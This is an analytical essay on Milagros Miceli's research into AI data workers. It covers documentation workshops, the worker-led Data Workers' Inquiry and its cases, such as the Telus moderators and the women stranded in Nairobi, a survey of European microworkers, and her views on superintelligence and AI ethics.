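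Indirect evidence suggests that workers' feedback could improve data. Rädsch and colleagues found that better instructions produced better outlines, so feedback that improves instructions would probably help too. Workers can also judge quality well. *Crowd Guilds* found that ratings by fellow workers predicted a person's accuracy better than the platform's acceptance rates did, in a two-week field experiment with 300 Mechanical Turk workers. But those workers were rating each other, not correcting a client's instructions. Nobody appears to have shown that feedback through documentation improves the data or working conditions.

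### Who pays for the truth

Miceli's dissertation, *Whose Truth?*, connects the fieldwork to the design work. She argues that clients can impose their preferred "truth values" on data as long as they can pay workers to apply them. A truth value is the answer that counts as correct, such as "Latinx or Hispanic" for a particular face, and once it is in the dataset it looks like a fact about the face. Miceli thinks documentation can make truth values contestable by recording who chose the categories and which workers objected, so that later users can see that somebody made a decision and could have made a different one.

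To contest a decision they can see, workers also need access to the record, someone who has to answer their objection, and enough security to raise it. The workshop participants mostly lacked all of these. Miceli's dissertation calls for better material conditions as well as documentation. The conditions probably need to improve first, because workers who fear for their income are unlikely to write down their objections.

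Research from outside Miceli's group supports her account of who benefits. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), a study of annotators, managers and clients, also found that annotation companies' procedures serve the companies and their clients more than the workers. Most of the annotators in the study worked at for-profit firms that label data for self-driving vehicles, so the pattern is not limited to impact sourcing. However, the researchers held the interviews by video and could not watch how people did the tasks. In *Platform Authority and Data Quality* (2023), Posada goes further than Miceli and describes the platforms' power to decide what counts as ground truth as "epistemic authoritarianism".

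### Guilds and precision labor in China

In their 2024 study of "guilds" on a Chinese data-work platform, Yang and Miceli describe them as a means of both empowering and controlling workers. The Venezuelan groups had a similar effect on a smaller scale, since the guides that helped members earn money also taught them to give the expected answer.

Miceli also co-wrote another recent paper on China, *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), based on nine months of fieldwork at several sites. The researchers use the term "precision labor" for the hidden and excessive work of turning ambiguous material into data that looks exact. If a client demands a near-perfect outline of a blurred object, for instance, a worker has to decide where the blur ends and may have to redraw the line until a reviewer accepts it. The researchers found that such demands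 damaged workers' health and finances. They recommend giving workers more say and question whether companies should pursue technical accuracy so relentlessly.

This adds to the earlier studies, in which the problems came mostly from the client's categories. Even a sensible category can harm workers if the client insists on more precision than the image allows. *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (2025), an earlier conference paper by Zhang, Yang and colleagues without Miceli, called the extra work "unnecessary". Fieldwork can show that the work is exhausting and that clients do not pay for all of it, but showing that it is unnecessary would require training models on looser labels and finding that they perform just as well.

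## Research led by data workers and its public use

During the documentation workshops, Alamo's managers could still turn down a workers-only session. Miceli's next project, the Data Workers' Inquiry, avoids that problem by leaving employers out. It pays data workers to study their own workplaces, and they publish the results under their own names or anonymously.

### Why Miceli changed method

By 2023 Miceli had published papers on her fieldwork, given talks about it and won awards. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* (2025), she writes that this success began to trouble her: "I built a career on those data workers' stories", while their conditions stayed the same. She is a little hard on herself, since Action Data had at least set up a course for its workers, but she had no example of better pay.

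In mid-2023 Miceli took a rough idea for the project to Dinika, then a doctoral student, and they turned it into a proposal. Funders lost interest once they understood that she wanted to pay data workers as researchers and let them name the companies they worked for. Timnit Gebru was the first to offer help. The Weizenbaum Institute dates the project's first phase from August 2023 to November 2024 and counts 15 workers in the first group, from Venezuela, Kenya, Syria and Germany. Miceli's team announced the project on 1 May 2024 and launched it later that year.

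### How an inquiry works

The model is a questionnaire that Karl Marx published in 1880, with 100 questions for French workers about their jobs. Marx wanted "exact and positive knowledge" of their conditions and thought only the workers could provide it. He also hoped that answering would make them more politically aware and more ready to act together. Other groups later adapted the questionnaire to other kinds of work, including call centres in 1999 and, more recently, delivery work in Scotland.

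Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025) describe their version of Marx's workers' inquiry in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. Marx wrote the questions for workers to answer, but in this version the workers, whom the team calls "community researchers", also decide what to ask.

The method has four principles. Workers steer the research towards what their communities need. The organising team treats them as the experts on their jobs, pays them, and lets them keep authorship and ownership of what they make. The findings should help workers organise, even if this means some loss of academic prestige. The team puts the workers' safety first, and each worker decides how much risk to take. These principles can conflict. For example, a podcast that names an employer is more useful for organising but more dangerous for the people speaking in it.

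An inquiry goes through four steps:

1. The team recruits workers, mostly through contacts from earlier research, and discusses goals, contracts and risks with them.
2. The workers get training in research methods and an adviser who shares their language or knows their subject. They then interview or survey colleagues, and each manages a budget for paying participants, illustrators and translators.
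3. They analyse the material and choose a format. Lawyers in each country check the work before it comes out.
4. The team publishes it under a free licence and supports any organising that follows. The licence allows journalists to use the material without asking workers to relive it in another interview.

Twenty-five data workers from ten countries produced 21 works between 2023 and 2025, including comics, podcasts, animated films and written reports. The team offered each worker 50 to 70 hours of work over two to three months at €35 an hour, or €1,750 to €2,450 in total. It chose that rate because an entry-level researcher in Germany earns about as much, and because it could not afford more.

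For a Venezuelan earning the $20 a week that Miceli and Posada found on the platforms, even the lower sum is nearly two years' income. This is fair pay for research, but it also gives a worker good reason to keep the organisers happy. Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that financial inequality increased the power imbalance between the two sides, but they do not discuss whether it could have influenced what the workers reported.

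### The Telus moderators in Germany

One inquiry came from three content moderators at Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcing company, who checked posts on Facebook and Instagram for Meta. They adapted Marx's questionnaire to their own job, adding questions about work-life balance and about turning content moderation into a proper profession. They used the questionnaire to interview colleagues, and chose to make a podcast so that other workers would hear it.

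All three had signed strict non-disclosure agreements, but they decided to name Telus and Meta. The team hired a studio and a producer. The moderators and their guests used pseudonyms and spoke German, because their accents in English might have identified them, and the team distorted their voices afterwards. German lawyers reviewed the recording before its release. In the podcast, the moderators complained that their trade union, ver.di, had given them no legal protection.

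They had reason to be careful. In Dachwitz's *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories* (2024), an interview for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Miceli said that a Telus moderator in Essen had suffered retaliation the year before for testifying at the Bundestag, the German parliament. Neither the interview nor the 2025 paper includes a reply from Telus or Meta.

After the podcast came out, a formal letter presented the group's complaints and demands to members of the European Parliament. Miceli read it aloud at a parliamentary hearing. This protected the moderators' identities, but it also meant she was again speaking for data workers, which she had wanted to stop doing. The paper doesn't report what the politicians did about the letter.

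Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, another community researcher and a Venezuelan living in Colombia, made an animated film about platform work after consulting colleagues in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. She used her own name but left out the names of the platforms. She and her colleagues then wrote a joint statement, which became the basis of her testimony at the European Parliament.

According to the 2025 paper, the moderators at Telus already had a works council, the elected body that represents employees in a German company, when they joined the project. Miceli writes that her team stood by them when they founded it, which could give the project too much credit.

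### Eleven women in Nairobi

Botlhokwa Ranta, who had moderated content for Meta at Sama in Kenya, interviewed other migrant women about violence and abuse there and about their dependence on work visas. She turned the interviews into a zine, a small illustrated magazine. Revisiting these accounts retraumatised her, and Miceli brought in a trauma therapist for her and the other community researchers. Miceli later wrote that she should have done so earlier.

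During her interviews, Ranta learned that a group of former Sama workers, mostly migrant women, were stranded in Nairobi. They had lost their jobs, and many had debts, unpaid rent and visas about to expire. Miceli's team and Superrr, a Berlin non-governmental organisation, raised money for them, and eleven women were able to get new passports and fly home.

Few research projects have such a concrete result. But while the money helped these women get away from the industry's problems, it did not change conditions for the workers who stayed. Miceli acknowledges that her team could not fundamentally change most data workers' material conditions, and writes that the solidarity it could offer "felt thin". Neither her essay nor the paper quotes Sama's response to the allegations.

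### What the inquiries can show

Community researchers had to be already involved in organising. The project's page *Our Methodology* calls this "a decisive sampling criterion". The requirement makes practical sense because organised workers are more likely to have the knowledge and contacts to deal with an angry employer. But people who join a union or works council probably have more complaints than their colleagues, and they may well interview people who agree with them. The inquiries can therefore show that an abuse happened and how it affected people, but not how common it is.

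Miceli does not always keep to that limit. In 2024 she told Dachwitz that most data workers are paid by the task and have signed non-disclosure agreements. But she had studied salaried workers at Alamo, and a European survey she worked on found that such agreements were uncommon among platform workers.

The method does offer access. Miceli says that she has interviewed around 100 data workers but will never know what it is like to depend on the work, whereas workers' own colleagues know what to ask and gain trust at once. This is plausible, especially given her earlier interviews. In Sofia some annotators answered in limited English, and at Alamo workers discussed documentation in front of their managers. A colleague who asks the same questions in private may well hear more. The 2025 paper does not compare the two kinds of interview, so it does not test this.

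The team also had to decide how far to edit the workers' drafts. Miceli worried about this almost daily and felt that each suggested change was "a small betrayal". Ranta, for instance, had gathered many interviews but struggled to turn them into a story, so the team helped her structure the zine and hired a copy editor. Readers cannot tell from the finished zine how much of its argument came from her rather than her advisers.

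One community researcher openly supported neoliberal economic policies and criticised socialism, which conflicted with the project's basis in Marx's ideas. If workers are the best authorities on their own situation, the organisers have no obvious grounds for dismissing a conclusion they dislike. Miceli and colleagues ask whether the method should accommodate such views, but leave the question open.

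Some academics asked what the team had contributed if the workers were the sole authors. The organisers also had trouble getting their institutions to recognise podcasts and zines as research, and that recognition matters for funding.

The workers disagreed about what to call themselves. Some moderators in Kenya considered themselves tech workers, while those in Germany insisted that they were data workers because their decisions help to train AI. A group of platform labellers did not want to be classed with moderators, who they thought had better legal protection. These differences are useful to know about for anyone who wants to organise all of them together.

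Miceli also says that two of the films, one by the Syrian annotator Yasser Alrayes and one by a Brazilian worker under the pseudonym Ruba, show a link between poor working conditions and poor data. A worker can explain how bad training led to a wrong label, but finding out how much such errors lower a dataset's quality would require measuring the labels. Miceli's fieldwork did not measure this either.

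### The report on European data workers

*Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), by Miceli and colleagues, is the better source for numbers. They ran interviews and focus groups in nine European countries between March 2023 and April 2024 and collected 577 questionnaires. The survey covers "microworkers", people who do small online tasks such as recording their voice or classifying a picture.

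Half of the respondents were 27 or younger, and 64% had at least a bachelor's degree. Three-quarters earned less than €50 a month from the work, and the median was €20 to €25. The report estimates that fewer than a fifth of microworkers depend on platforms as their main source of income. Olivia, the Venezuelan who paid for her insulin with her Tasksource earnings, was in a very different situation.

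Miceli and colleagues object to the idea that microworkers choose this work freely, but their own figures are mixed. About a quarter of respondents did it because they had no other paid work, while 34% had a permanent salaried job. A third of the respondents lived in Portugal, so the figures may not be typical of Europe as a whole. The complaint about withheld pay is stronger, because a platform that arbitrarily keeps a worker's money is in the wrong even if she could manage without it.

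On 22 February 2024, a panel of microworkers presented their grievances at a forum in the European Parliament. Unions and campaigners at the forum were pressing for the Platform Workers Directive, a European law on platform work, and later added the panel's demands to their campaign material. The report recommends that lawmakers treat microworkers as platform workers, since policy had mostly dealt with jobs tied to a place, such as driving and delivery. This is one of the more specific regulatory proposals that Miceli has put her name to, and it concerns labour law rather than limits on AI models.

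### Superintelligence and AI ethics

Miceli's best-known statement on superintelligence is *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, an essay she wrote with Williams and Gebru that *Noema* magazine published in October 2022. They argue that superintelligent machines with their own agency are "far from reality" and that talk of them distracts people from the harm AI companies do to workers. They want AI ethics to focus on stopping the exploitation of workers, whereas most researchers had worked on removing bias from data or making models more transparent.

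The claim about distraction is hard to assess. Williams and colleagues point to the wide coverage of a Google engineer's claim that a chatbot was sentient, but they do not show that labour would have received more attention without that coverage, and people can worry about both labour and sentient machines. "Far from reality" was also a judgement about AI in 2022, and the essay gives no technical reason why such machines could not exist later.

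They make a more interesting economic argument, that harmful AI products would spread more slowly if companies could not exploit workers, because the companies' calculations would change. Higher costs do usually slow a business down, but how much depends on the share of a system's cost that goes on data work, which they do not estimate.

They also want well-paid engineers to support badly paid workers, because companies are more reluctant to lose engineers. They cite Amazon, which fired two designers, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, hours after the pair's climate group invited office staff to hear warehouse workers talk about conditions during the pandemic. The US labour board found the firings illegal, and Amazon settled with both women. The case suggests that such alliances worry managers, but also shows that well-paid employees can lose their jobs over them.

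In *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (2023), Miceli and Williams distance themselves both from people who predict an inevitable crisis and from those who praise AI as "a new Messiah". They write that any present or future harm from AI is "a direct result of deliberate human decisions".

This is where Williams and Miceli differ most from researchers who worry about extinction, who mainly fear a system that does something its makers neither chose nor foresaw. Williams and Miceli could fairly reply that whoever chose to build and release the system is still responsible, but that does not make the accident less likely. Both texts are joint work, so they show a position that Miceli endorsed rather than her own forecast about artificial general intelligence or human extinction.

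Miceli gave her own views in a public lecture in Buenos Aires in late 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *The Dark Side of the AI Industry* relays an account of it from the Argentine news outlet Ámbito, so the English wording may not be exactly hers. She described the exploitation of creative work, labour and natural resources, and said that companies deliberately hide data workers to avoid costs and responsibility. She added that a data centre creates only about 150 to 200 lasting jobs, roughly as many as a large supermarket, and that the supermarket might pollute less and be more valuable.

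In the same lecture she said that AI "does not create" and only extracts and mixes what people have made, with poor results. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude has since settled that problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, with a counterexample whose formal version passed computer proof checkers. That result is hard to describe as a poor mixture of existing work. Her claims about labour do not depend on this, because a moderator in Nairobi needs decent pay and psychological support whether or not the model she helps to train can prove theorems.

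"Technology is not bad per se", Miceli told Dachwitz in 2024, pointing out that workers can use it to find each other and organise. In Buenos Aires she objected that a few corporations own the data, the infrastructure and the labour, which gives them the power to decide what counts as true. This extends her dissertation's argument about clients and labels to the whole industry.

### New inquiries and Data Workers United

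In *This is Capitalism*, added to the project in 2026, a worker using the name Luciana describes outsourcing companies in Spain that label language data for Apple. Drawing on her own experience and interviews with colleagues, she accuses her employer of illegally paying workers different wages depending on the language they work in. Some of her colleagues have gone to court or joined unions. The project's summary of her report includes no response from Apple or the employer.

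Other inquiries deal with work that hardly existed when Miceli began her fieldwork. Michael Geoffrey Asia writes about workers who pose as AI companions. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes his days in Kenya, when he labelled pornography for eight hours and then started a second job, exchanging sexual messages with people as the human behind a chatbot. Susana Opazo in Chile films herself doing housework so that developers can train robots on the videos.

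Miceli also makes her case in the films *Ghost in the Machine* and *In the Belly of AI*. The US news programme Democracy Now! broadcast the trailer for *In the Belly of AI* in August 2026.

Kenyan workers have founded the Data Labelers Association, and Miceli's team helped to organise its launch event. The association now examines researchers as well as employers. It scheduled a webinar titled *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* for 23 October 2026, on a subject close to the question Miceli had asked herself three years earlier.

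At the end of November 2026, more than a hundred people met online to start Data Workers United, a network that DAIR and Superrr set up with data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, the United States and Germany. According to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026), the network will offer training and support for labour disputes over the next two years, and hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027. Miceli said that the AI boom was making technology executives enormously rich while data workers worked hardest and gained least. The network is funded by a philanthropic organisation linked to eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. This money makes it possible to organise across borders, but it also makes the network dependent on a fortune made in the technology industry.
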